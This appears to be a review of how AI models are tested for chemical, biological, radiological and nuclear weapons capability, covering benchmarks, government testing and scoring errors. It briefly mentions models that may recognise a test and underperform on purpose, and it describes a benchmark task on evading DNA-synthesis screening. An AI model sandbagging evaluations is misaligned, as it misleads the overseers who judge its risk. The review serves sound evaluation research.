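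A model with access to software can now do some biological work itself instead of advising a person. SecureBio built the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark to measure this ability and described it in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). Its three tasks are writing code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Each task corresponds to a step towards obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence, but together they do not cover every step.

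The model works with programming tools and submits a finished product, such as a script, and a computer program checks it against fixed criteria. Automatic grading lets researchers run the tasks many times and apply the same standard to every model. Because the model has to produce something that works, it cannot succeed by recognising the right answer in a list, as it can with question sets.

For the expert baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience. All had at least a year of molecular biology lab experience and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task and received $200 for each one they finished. The researchers forbade them to use AI, monitored their screens and compared their work with models' answers. The researchers corrected simple coding errors, such as wrong indentation, before scoring.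 The experts averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on the screening task and 20% on the robot task.

These baselines are probably lower than the same experts could have achieved with more time. The researchers scored 34 submissions and excluded two as incomplete. The experts spent 175 hours in total, or nearly five hours per submission, so most must have used almost all the time allowed. Each average also comes from only nine to thirteen people. The results are good evidence that models can do in one session what qualified people often fail to do in an afternoon, but weaker evidence that those people could not have done it at all.

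Eight models attempted each task ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on the robot task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on fragment design, but it refused more than half of the samples, and the score covers only those it attempted. Models did worst on the screening task, which has no published procedure to follow.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, so Liu and colleagues can't be right that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. The refusals are reassuring about the models as released, but they leave the models' underlying ability on that task unknown. The two open-weight models in the study, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, rarely refused.

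The researchers also checked whether success on the robot task carried over to a real laboratory. They used an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, and harmless DNA from a commercial kit. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot, ran the code it wrote and passed back any error messages. All three experiments produced the intended DNA.

The model succeeded more often in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task, which is unusual for a benchmark. The researchers think this is probably because the model did not always check its own code in the simulation, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept sending errors back to the model until the code ran. A benchmark that tests a model working alone may therefore understate what the model can do with a little help from a person.

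SecureBio's summary for general readers, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, concludes that AI is meaningfully expanding access to certain technical steps. The results make this plausible but do not demonstrate it, because no beginners took part. Someone who cannot judge whether a design is correct, or who has no laboratory, might gain much less than the models' scores suggest.

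### Working down from the threat chain

WMDP's writers started from the stages of an attack, but the biology score is a single percentage that weights every question equally. Ackerman and colleagues built the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework to keep each question linked to its stage. They describe the framework in three papers from December 2025, and its first version covers only bacteria.

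They illustrate the problem with two imaginary models that take a test of 100 questions, ten on each of ten aspects of risk. One model answers four questions correctly on every aspect. The other answers every question correctly on five aspects and none on the other five. The totals are 40 and 50, but the ten-point difference is little help in judging which model is more dangerous. A related problem is that ten or twenty questions may all depend on one skill. If a new model acquires that skill, its total jumps as though it had improved in many ways.

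Ackerman and colleagues also argue that WMDP concentrates on sophisticated threats. Small groups with little training are more likely to attempt an attack than capable states, and they have more to gain from a model's help. Their questions would be more basic, and some would not be about biology, because an attacker also has to choose a target and avoid discovery.

The framework starts with nine broad categories of activity, from deciding to seek a biological weapon to keeping the plot secret. The researchers drafted these and revised them with ten biosecurity experts, who helped divide them into 27 elements. They call the result a schema rather than a chain because an attacker may follow different routes or return to an earlier stage.

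The same experts then listed the tasks an attacker would have to complete for each element, 117 in all. They left out tasks common to terrorism in general and marked each of the others as essential or merely helpful. They also favoured tasks likely to remain necessary for at least five years, which makes the test less likely to lose its relevance before researchers have used it on several generations of models.

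Next, seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote questions that an attacker might ask to complete each task. At least three people worked on every task. The researchers removed duplicates, questions about terrorism in general, and questions that people could easily answer without AI, which cut the total from 2,991 to 1,361. Acquisition and production account for 547 of the remaining questions (40%), while the smallest category has 30. An overall average would therefore depend much more on those two categories than on the others, which is a good reason to report categories separately.

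These questions still had to be turned into prompts, the exact wording that a model receives. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts. People wrote some of them in a web-based process, others came from exercises in which participants played attackers, and the rest came from existing benchmarks. The researchers removed duplicates and poor prompts, tested whether each one could reveal uplift, and kept 1,010 as the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark.

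The framework's most useful idea is its test for uplift. The researchers tried to answer each prompt with ordinary search tools and kept the prompts that were hard to answer this way. Some of the information did not seem to be online. Some was scattered across so many places that finding it might take hours, some needed further analysis, and some searches gave a wrong answer. A good answer from a model is then some evidence of uplift, because the researchers had already found the prompt hard to answer by searching.

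In effect, this makes the internet-only comparison when prompts are selected rather than during a trial. It is much cheaper than recruiting a control group for every model, but like any fixed control, it can go out of date. A prompt that people couldn't answer with a search engine in 2025 may be easy to answer with one in 2027, and a good answer to it will still be counted as uplift unless someone repeats the searches.

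### The pilot

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a first trial of the 1,010 prompts on one openly available model. The researchers withheld the model's name because it refused so few prompts, about 8%. It might have refused more if they had not reworded the prompts to reduce refusals. The researchers also discarded a few irrelevant answers, which left 942 to assess.

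The prompts ask for long written answers and have no answer key, so people have to judge them. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations each rated between 200 and 400 answers. They gave each answer a score from 0 to 10 for accuracy, for completeness and for the hazard it would pose if it became public. The researchers set a cautious threshold of 6 and a more tolerant one of 8, and counted the answers that reached each:

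| Rating | Answers scoring 6 or more | Answers scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Nearly nine in ten answers were mostly accurate, but only one in ten was also reasonably complete and a possible hazard. Completeness averaged 4.75, which on the experts' scale means a typical answer covered some of the necessary steps but probably not enough to succeed. A test that counted only correct answers would have made this model look far more dangerous than the experts judged it to be. This is probably the pilot's most important result, because WMDP and LAB-Bench score only correctness.

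Ackerman and colleagues converted the percentages into school grades, gave the model a B+ at the cautious threshold and an A− at the tolerant one, and concluded that it posed a relatively low risk. The grades are less trustworthy than the ratings because one of the three measures behind them has inconsistent figures. This measure counts answers that were either hazardous or both accurate and complete. At the cautious threshold, its overall figure is 47.6%, but the figures for the nine categories range from 75.9% to 94.4%. An overall percentage can't be lower than every category's percentage, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

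The researchers also seem to have swapped two columns when they converted percentages to grades. The published conversion table has a stricter column for the cautious threshold and a more lenient one for the tolerant threshold. If they had applied the columns as labelled, the cautious grade would have been about a C. This matters because they suggest that a developer could hold back a release if a new model's cautious grade fell to a C or lower.

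The pilot tested only one model, so it could not show a trend, and no people answered the prompts to provide a human baseline. To use the set over several years, researchers would have to keep the experts' standards constant. The pilot team discarded any rating that was more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. This changed the medians by less than 2%, but the members of a new panel could agree with each other just as well and still be stricter than the old panel. Researchers could detect such a shift by including some of the pilot's answers in each later round without telling the raters which they were.

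Expert grading is also slow. In the pilot, fifteen people each rated 200 to 400 answers, for a total of 3,000 to 6,000 ratings for a single model, whereas a computer can grade WMDP in minutes. Ackerman and colleagues point out that this is still far less work than red teaming, in which specialists probe a model at length for dangerous behaviour.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes a rival framework, calls the work an important step towards realistic threat scenarios, but objects that it concentrates on separate tasks and has no explicit scale for how serious a misuse has become. It chose WMDP for its own comparison, as the most standard point of reference.

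### How quickly models have outgrown the tests

WMDP's continued popularity is awkward, because it stopped distinguishing the best models some time ago. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most of the public biology tests that Ho and Berg examined. By June 2025 they were clearly above the experts and close to the maximum on most of them, including WMDP and LAB-Bench. The record for the tests in this section is as follows:

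| Test | Human experts | Models | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Behind the best models by June 2025 | Near the maximum by June 2025 | Very little |
| LAB-Bench | Behind the best models by June 2025 | Near the maximum on most parts by June 2025 | Little |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | 48% in late 2025, about 60% in 2026 | Considerable |
| ABC-Bench, robot task | 20% | 100% in 2026 | None |
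| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 33% | 100% in 2026, with many refusals | None |
| ABC-Bench, screening task | 22% | Above the experts in 2026, but the lowest of the three tasks | Some |

Switching from questions to tasks did not delay saturation for long. Anthropic and OpenAI were already using the ABC-Bench tasks in 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in June 2026, models had perfect scores on two of the three. Format seems to have mattered less than whether the necessary knowledge had been published. WMDP, LAB-Bench and the two saturated ABC-Bench tasks all rely on published facts or well-documented procedures. Models can still improve their scores on the virology test and the screening task, which require knowledge that is hard to find or a method that nobody has published. Six results are too few to establish a rule, and these two tests may simply be harder, but the pattern suggests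 that questions requiring hard-to-find or unpublished knowledge will stay useful longer.

A test can also stop being useful to a decision-maker before models reach the maximum score. The virology test can still show that a model scoring 60% is measurably better than one scoring 48%, but a developer that used "scores above the experts" as its warning sign would have received the same warning for both. In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported a similar problem with its own thresholds. Most of the models it tested had already exceeded the one for biological knowledge, and it warned that such thresholds could be obsolete within months of publication.

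The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark's accuracy ratings may stop being useful sooner than its completeness ratings. In the pilot, almost two thirds of the answers already scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, so those scores have limited room to rise. Only 13% scored that high for completeness, which leaves much more room to measure progress in later models.

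## Gaps in chemical, radiological and nuclear testing

Two reports from 2026 show how few automated tests cover the other three kinds of weapon. The table counts the tests that Amazon reported in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* and those that Reflection used to assess weapons risk in the *Beam Model Technical Report*:

| Domain | Nova 2.0 Lite | Beam |
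|---|---|---|
| Biological | 4 | 7 |
| Chemical | 2 | 1 |
| Radiological | None | None |
| Nuclear | None | None |

Chemical, radiological and nuclear testing has gaps partly because developers regard biological weapons as the most dangerous. The other three domains also have their own obstacles, such as a shortage of practical tests in chemistry and secrecy laws in the nuclear field.

### Five ways a model could help

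Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, made an early attempt to cover all four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). His paper *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (2024) lists five ways a language model might help someone produce a weapon. The model could outline the production process, troubleshoot problems the user describes, write code to simulate a step or check a design, design parts, or send a design to a manufacturer.

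Stewart considered some of these more serious than others. He thought an AI model would add little by outlining a process, because outlines are probably already available in books and online. He expected more from code and simulation, because engineers already rely on computer models for much of this work. The last route, designing parts, was hypothetical because the AI models of early 2024 could not do it. AI models have since improved at comparable tasks in biology, where some now get perfect scores for writing laboratory robot code.

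Stewart would also ask of any output whether the model plays a new role or only repackages what is online, and especially whether it can pass on tacit knowledge. These questions are close to asking about uplift, but he proposed no tasks or scoring, and he warned that each technology needs its own examination because the production processes have so little in common. His framework is therefore most useful as a checklist of what existing tests leave out. In biology, the Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting, and ABC-Bench covers coding and design. The main public chemistry test mostly measures recall, which is closest to the kind of help that worried Stewart least.

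### Chemistry

That test is the set of 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. They cover general chemistry and the knowledge someone might need to make, obtain, purify, analyse or use a hazardous substance. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite answered 71% correctly, compared with 66% for Nova Premier and 63% for the older Nova 1.0 Pro. Reflection gave the same questions to Beam, which scored 62.4%, and to other open models, which scored between 58.6% and 78.2%.

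Amazon and Reflection tested their models differently, so these figures do not show that Nova 2.0 Lite knows more chemistry than Beam. Amazon reported the best result from three reasoning settings. Reflection did not let its models reason or write an answer. It compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the letters A to D and counted the most probable letter as the model's choice. Scores from the same company are easier to compare, but small gaps still mean little. Treating the 408 questions as a sample of all those the writers could have asked gives a score near 70% a margin of error of about four points. The two best open models, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2, were 0.7 points apart, or about three questions.

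The expert baseline does little to distinguish between models, because every model that either company tested beat it by at least 15 points. The newsletter osint4cbrne puts the baseline at 43.3% in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, citing *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

Reflection acknowledges in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that WMDP's chemistry questions exclude multi-step tasks and information too sensitive to publish. Yet it concludes, from this test and an outside assessment, that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of publicly available science. Because the questions exclude sensitive information, the WMDP score can't show whether Beam's knowledge goes beyond the public literature.

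Chemistry also lacks an established equivalent of the practical tests in biology. Scale AI's DualChem adds questions, but a person who understands a reaction may still be unable to carry it out safely or produce much of the substance. Quantity matters more for chemical weapons than for biological ones because a chemical cannot multiply after its release, as an infectious agent can. Making more requires supplies, equipment and engineering skill, which multiple-choice questions cannot test well.

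In 2024, OpenAI had biosecurity and chemistry experts test its o1 model for this kind of practical help. They explored 34 scenarios in which the model might assist with new chemical or biological threats, and rated 22 as medium risk and 12 as low, according to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024). They found the model good at summarising published work but saw no significant uplift in designing workable new threats. Such an exercise can go deeper than a question set, but it is hard to repeat consistently on the next model. OpenAI also did not report the chemical scenarios separately.

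OpenAI later adopted a policy that gives chemistry even less attention. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts biological and chemical weapons in one category and uses biological tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold for either, on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe. This is a good reason to test biology first, but it does not show that biology scores can stand in for chemistry scores.

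The newsletter objects that such a substitute works only while the two risks rise together, and the 2026 results give this some support. From Nova 1.0 Pro to Nova 2.0 Lite, the WMDP biology score stayed at about 82% while the chemistry score rose by eight points. A developer watching only the WMDP biology questions would have missed the rise in chemistry, although two harder biology tests that Amazon also ran, on virology and laboratory protocols, showed large gains. Beam came first among the open models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but finished nearly 16 points behind the leader in chemistry.

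The newsletter also claims support from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban and published a report on AI in March 2026. That claim is weaker, because the commentary cited for it dates from November 2025. Its own proposal is to test whether models can help analysts detect a secret chemical weapons programme from public records. This test would be useful to inspectors, but it would measure help to defenders, so it could not serve as a baseline for uplift.

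### Tests of ability and tests of refusal

Several datasets with "chemical" or "CBRN" in their descriptions mainly measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so counting them all exaggerates how much testing of ability there is. The osint4cbrne list of chemical tests includes ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 items, and SoSBench, which has 3,000 prompts based on regulations in six scientific fields. ChemSafetyBench tests some knowledge, through questions about the properties of chemicals and the laws that apply to them. But both datasets are meant to assess safety, and neither would show how much a model could help someone if it stopped refusing.

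Reflection tested biological refusals with BioTIER, which has 398 requests that a model should decline and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. A model loses the point if it responds to a dangerous request, even if its answer is wrong. Two models with very different knowledge of biology would therefore get the same score if they declined the same requests. For the WMDP chemistry questions, Reflection instead reads the model's preferred letter directly from the probabilities, so the model cannot refuse and the score reflects only knowledge.

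Some tests measure both a model's knowledge and its caution. Amazon's second chemistry test uses images of the structures of 105 chemicals, which experts classified as dangerous, safe or contested. A model should answer accurately about the safe ones and decline harmful questions about the dangerous ones. A combined score could rise because the model had learned more chemistry, because it had become more cautious, or both. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* reports the two separately in words. It places the model's accuracy between those of Nova Premier and Nova 1.0 Pro and describes the model as safer than Premier on dangerous questions.

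OpenAI's nuclear and radiological assessment of o1 shows how much refusals can affect a risk rating. Nine experts had 42 conversations with a version of the model that had not been through safety training. The final ratings were low risk for 32 conversations and medium for 10, after further reviewers lowered four initial ratings of high. The finished model refused every prompt that the experts had rated medium or high, and OpenAI gave it an overall rating of low. That rating may be fair for the product as released, but researchers tracking whether models are becoming more capable need the ratings of the version without safety training, because improved refusals would not change them.

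### Radiological weapons

There are fewer tests of ability for radiological weapons than for chemical ones. WMDP has no radiological questions, and neither Amazon nor Reflection reports using a public test in this domain. OpenAI used specially written questions to test o1. Developers appear to have no standard radiological benchmark, though a published one may exist.

OpenAI's set has 87 multiple-choice questions on radiological and nuclear topics that require expert or tacit knowledge, and o1 answered 70% correctly. OpenAI gives no human score for this test, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 70% is impressive. The same document does give human scores for a biological test of tacit knowledge. The median expert scored 57% on that test and a consensus of experts scored 80%, so a score of 70% would fall between them.

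The set also combines two domains in one percentage, so a model could improve on radiological topics and get worse on nuclear ones without any change in its score. One nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote all the questions, and OpenAI mentions no second reviewer. By contrast, at least two experts checked every WMDP question. More reviewers may be hard to find because the field is small. When Gupta and colleagues recruited technical experts to judge plans in all four domains, their radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people.

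Amazon's human study of Nova 2.0 Lite found meaningful uplift only in radiological planning, and the company strengthened its filters and monitoring in response. None of its six automated tests covered that domain, so a developer relying on them alone would have had no warning.

A radiological benchmark would still need careful interpretation, because the main thing a would-be attacker lacks is radioactive material, which a model can't supply. A large gain in knowledge may change very little for someone without access to any, but it could matter a good deal to someone who already has access, perhaps through a job, since the remaining technical work is probably less demanding than in the other domains. A chemical score is also incomplete without information about supplies, but laboratory work is a larger part of the difficulty there, so a good test of skill would capture more of it.

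### Nuclear weapons and secrecy law

Nuclear testing has the additional problem that much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law. In the United States, the main statute is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material for them, except for information the government has declassified. People generally need a security clearance to see it. The government has long held that the category includes information that private citizens work out for themselves, so a company can't avoid the law by hiring people who have never held a clearance.

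Classification affects every stage of making a nuclear benchmark. The people best qualified to write hard questions have clearances, and they aren't allowed to put the classified information they know into an ordinary dataset. Writers without clearances can use only public information, and they may not know which of their questions concern steps that are difficult in practice. If a question contains Restricted Data, the benchmark's owner must keep it on approved computers. Evaluators then can't send it to a commercial model over the internet, so the developer has to install the model in a secure facility.

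Grading is also restricted, since only graders with a clearance can have the answer key. They can't freely tell the developer which answers were right, because that would confirm classified information. The developer might receive only an overall score, which would be of limited use for finding out what the model knows or removing that knowledge.

Export controls can apply even where nothing is classified. Stewart points out that they cover technical assistance with weapons and dual-use technology, and that a company could break them if its model gave such assistance to foreign nationals. His concern is with companies that offer chatbots, but the controls could also complicate a test with an international team of graders.

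OpenAI's testing of o1 shows what a company can do within these limits. Besides the 87 expert questions, OpenAI used 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering by the same author, which emphasized topics relevant to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The finished o1 scored 20% higher on these than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data and acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess some steps. It wrote that a full evaluation would require the US Department of Energy.

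OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological capabilities as a "research category". OpenAI uses this term for areas that it does not yet track with formal thresholds, either because they need more study before it can measure them rigorously or because they do not directly cause harm. If a model turned out to have such capabilities, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the government and allow for the complications of handling classified information.

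### What is public about government testing

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, can run tests that companies cannot. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for an advanced commercial model. Testers red-teamed the models to find out whether people could misuse them for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. When the programme became public that November, Firstpost reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings.

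The main public result, announced in August 2025, was a monitoring tool. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that after a year of tests, the company and the agency began to develop protections together. They produced a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that it was based on a list of risk indicators from the NNSA. Anthropic tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, and the agency confirmed whether it had judged them correctly. Its accuracy was 96%. Anthropic had introduced it on a small share of Claude's traffic before the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

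The 96% describes how well the classifier recognises a worrying conversation. It is not a score on a nuclear safety test of Claude, and it would be the same whether Claude's answers were expert or useless. The underlying tests of Claude presumably produced evidence about its abilities, but the public can't tell from the classifier whether later models became more capable.

A fixed set of secret questions would show a trend across models more clearly than red teaming would, even if the NNSA published its red-teaming results, because red teamers can change their approach with each model. The agency could hold the questions, run successive models on them in its own facilities, and release only the change in score. In a statement quoted by Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard for a private company to evaluate nuclear risks alone. It planned to share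 its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could arrange similar safeguards with the NNSA. If several developers agreed to the same secret test, the government could also compare their models.

### Whether control of materials makes nuclear tests less urgent

A nuclear benchmark may not be worth this much effort. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* points to the physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, such as getting specialised equipment and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. The company concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats. The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models for chemical and biological terrorism* similarly judges that models are more likely to help terrorists with chemical and biological weapons, because nuclear technology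 is complex and radiological materials are hard to acquire.

This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons and small groups. Stewart lists the industrial stages a nuclear programme can involve, from mining uranium to manufacturing the weapon, and each needs its own expertise. Even with a model that answered every nuclear physics question correctly, a small group would still lack the facilities and the material. If evaluators can fund only one new test, they would probably learn more about the risk from such groups from a practical chemistry test.

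The argument is less persuasive for governments that already have nuclear facilities. They may lack expertise in particular steps, and Stewart's concern about code and simulation applies most clearly to them. A test based on public knowledge would also reveal least about these governments, since they probably know that material already. A secret test run by the NNSA would suit this threat better than another public question set.

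The argument also depends on which obstacle a test measures. The nuclear scenario in Gupta and colleagues' study concerned obtaining nuclear material and moving it across a border, not producing a weapon, and the graders included experts with experience in intelligence and law enforcement. The absence of nuclear uplift in the study therefore concerns smuggling and can't be compared with a score on reactor physics or weapon design. If controls on materials are what keep nuclear weapons out of reach, the most relevant test is whether a model helps people get around those controls, which a benchmark of nuclear science would not measure.

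## Errors between a model's ability and its score

A test that covers the right subject can still give an inaccurate score. Errors can enter when an evaluator puts each question to the model, marks the answers against a key, averages the marks and, usually, compares the average with a human result. An error that affects all models equally has little effect on the trend in scores, but one that varies from model to model can be mistaken for a change in ability.

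### Getting the model's best answer

A model's answer depends partly on how the evaluator asks. Researchers call the work of getting a model's best performance elicitation, and weak elicitation understates ability. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on the safety testing of an open-weight coding model, describes several elicitation choices. Meta tried a range of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question) and reported the highest score in each area. On written chemistry and biology questions, the model did best with no system prompt. Meta also allowed very long answers, so that a length limit would not cut off a model's reasoning. When a model gave its choice in the wrong format, Meta used another model to work out which option the answer referred to, because the marking program could otherwise have counted correct answers as wrong.

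Reporting the best score from several settings slightly overstates a model's ability, because one setting will usually do better than the rest by luck. This can distort a comparison if the evaluator tries several settings for a new model but only one for an old model.

A model also scores lower when it is tested without tools it could have in real use, such as literature search or software. Meta gave models tools for some LAB-Bench questions, but warned that good tools can hide differences between models, since a weak model with a good search tool may find the same answer as a strong one. Meta did not retrain its model to weaken the safeguards because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is questionable for a model anyone can download and modify, so the scores may understate what a skilled group could get from it.

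Refusals cause a larger problem. Zhang and colleagues scored refused tasks as zero in the Long-Form Virology test. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 42% if refusals count as wrong and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. If it had answered everything, it could have scored anywhere from 42% to 82%, and 70% is a fair estimate only if the refused questions were about as hard as the others. A developer that strengthens its safety training can therefore release a more knowledgeable model with a lower score.

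Evaluators can avoid this by testing a version without safety training, as OpenAI did with o1, or at least by publishing the refusal rate next to the score. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals alone, gave 19 models biology prompts in groups of three. The prompts in each group had the same task but different biological targets and risk classifications. If a model answers one prompt in a group and refuses another, the reason is probably the apparent risk, not the type of task. Counting only outright refusals can miss less obvious ones. In its cybersecurity tests, Meta noticed that one model sometimes described a general strategy without carrying it out, and considered this a possible "soft refusal".

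A low score often doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability, the evaluator prompted it poorly or safeguards blocked its answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that would make this clearer. Developers would state the exact model version, the active safeguards, how they elicited answers and how many times they ran the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. Some models may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, and better prompting would not necessarily correct this.

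### Right answers without the knowledge

On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing will be right 25% of the time. The usual correction assumes that a test taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly:

- share known = (score − 25%) / 75%

Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions, compared with an expert baseline of 43.3%. Corrected for guessing, these scores correspond to knowing about 50% and 24% of the answers. Guessing therefore makes Beam's lead look smaller, at 19 points instead of about 25. The correction is only approximate, because a person who can rule out two options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and the formula counts some of those lucky guesses as knowledge.

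Guessing raises scores much less on SecureBio's multiple-response tests. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and a test taker must judge every one correctly to get the point. Random guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten. But this format can considerably understate a test taker's knowledge. If mistakes are independent, someone who judges 90% of individual statements correctly would get about 66% of four-statement questions and 35% of ten-statement ones.

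All-or-nothing marking can also make progress look sudden. If accuracy on individual statements rises from 90% to 95%, the score on ten-statement questions rises from 35% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted how many selections a participant would have to add or remove to match the correct answer. Novices with models came closer to the correct answer on this measure too, so strict marking does not fully explain their advantage.

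The correction for guessing does not work if the options give the answer away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models the answer options from WMDP's biology section without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three chose the correct option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. Three models guessing independently at random would be expected to do this on about 20.

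Part of the explanation is that the longest option is often correct. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing it gives a score of 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%, and adds that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. In the same paper, a small Google model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, and for 39 of these it still did so without seeing the question.

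These shortcuts can change a score considerably. A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 53% on the full set, 73% on the 405 questions that the other models had answered from the options alone, and 43% on the remaining 868. If 50% is the true floor, a score of 82% on the full set would correspond to knowing about 64% of the answers, compared with 76% under the usual correction.

That adjustment may go too far, because answering from the options alone can require knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined models' written reasoning and found that they used shallow cues but also recalled facts, ruled out false options and inferred the missing question. A model that can do this with virology options knows some virology. *BenchMarker* (2026) defines shortcuts more narrowly, flagging a question only if a majority of three models choose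 correctly from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. An evaluator who removes every question that models can answer from the options, as O'Brien and colleagues did, will also remove some that test real knowledge. Reporting scores on both the full and the reduced set would show how much the removal affects the result.

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data or within reach of its search tools, can also let a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. WMDP is public, so a model may have learned its answers. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this concern by including a model whose training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that test questions can inflate scores even if they only resemble the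 training data.

Familiarity with the multiple-choice format matters less. O'Brien and colleagues trained two models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after filtering out research biology, and the models' scores on the 868 questions rose by only about two points.

People can also benefit from contamination. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found the full questions from two public tests online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one test early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. If an internet-only group copied published answers, its score would rise and the measured uplift would fall. Contamination can therefore lead a study to overstate a model's ability and understate its uplift.

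Keeping a test private prevents most contamination, and a partly private test can help detect it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) published 2,500 very difficult questions on dozens of academic subjects and held back others. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them or on something close to them.

### Mistakes in the answer key

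The next step is marking, which depends on an accurate answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%, because its answers to those questions would be marked wrong. Key errors also shrink the differences between models. Suppose each question has four options and a model's wrong answers fall evenly across the wrong options, so that it occasionally matches a faulty key by luck. A model that is right 80% of the time would then score about 73%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score about 81%, so a 10-point improvement would appear as less than 9. A score well above 90% on such a test would be suspicious, because the model would have to be repeating the key's mistakes.

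The error rate in answers to hard science questions can be higher than the assumed ten per cent. FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later did its own check and put the figure at 18%. The difference suggests that specialists disagree about some answers.

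How the exam's organisers selected questions probably made this worse. They rejected any question that leading models could answer, and The Decoder reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. A question with a wrong answer key tends to pass this filter because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Any test that selects questions because models get them wrong has this problem.

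For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The review may have favoured models slightly because it used disagreement between models and the answer key as one sign of an error, although experts made the final decisions.

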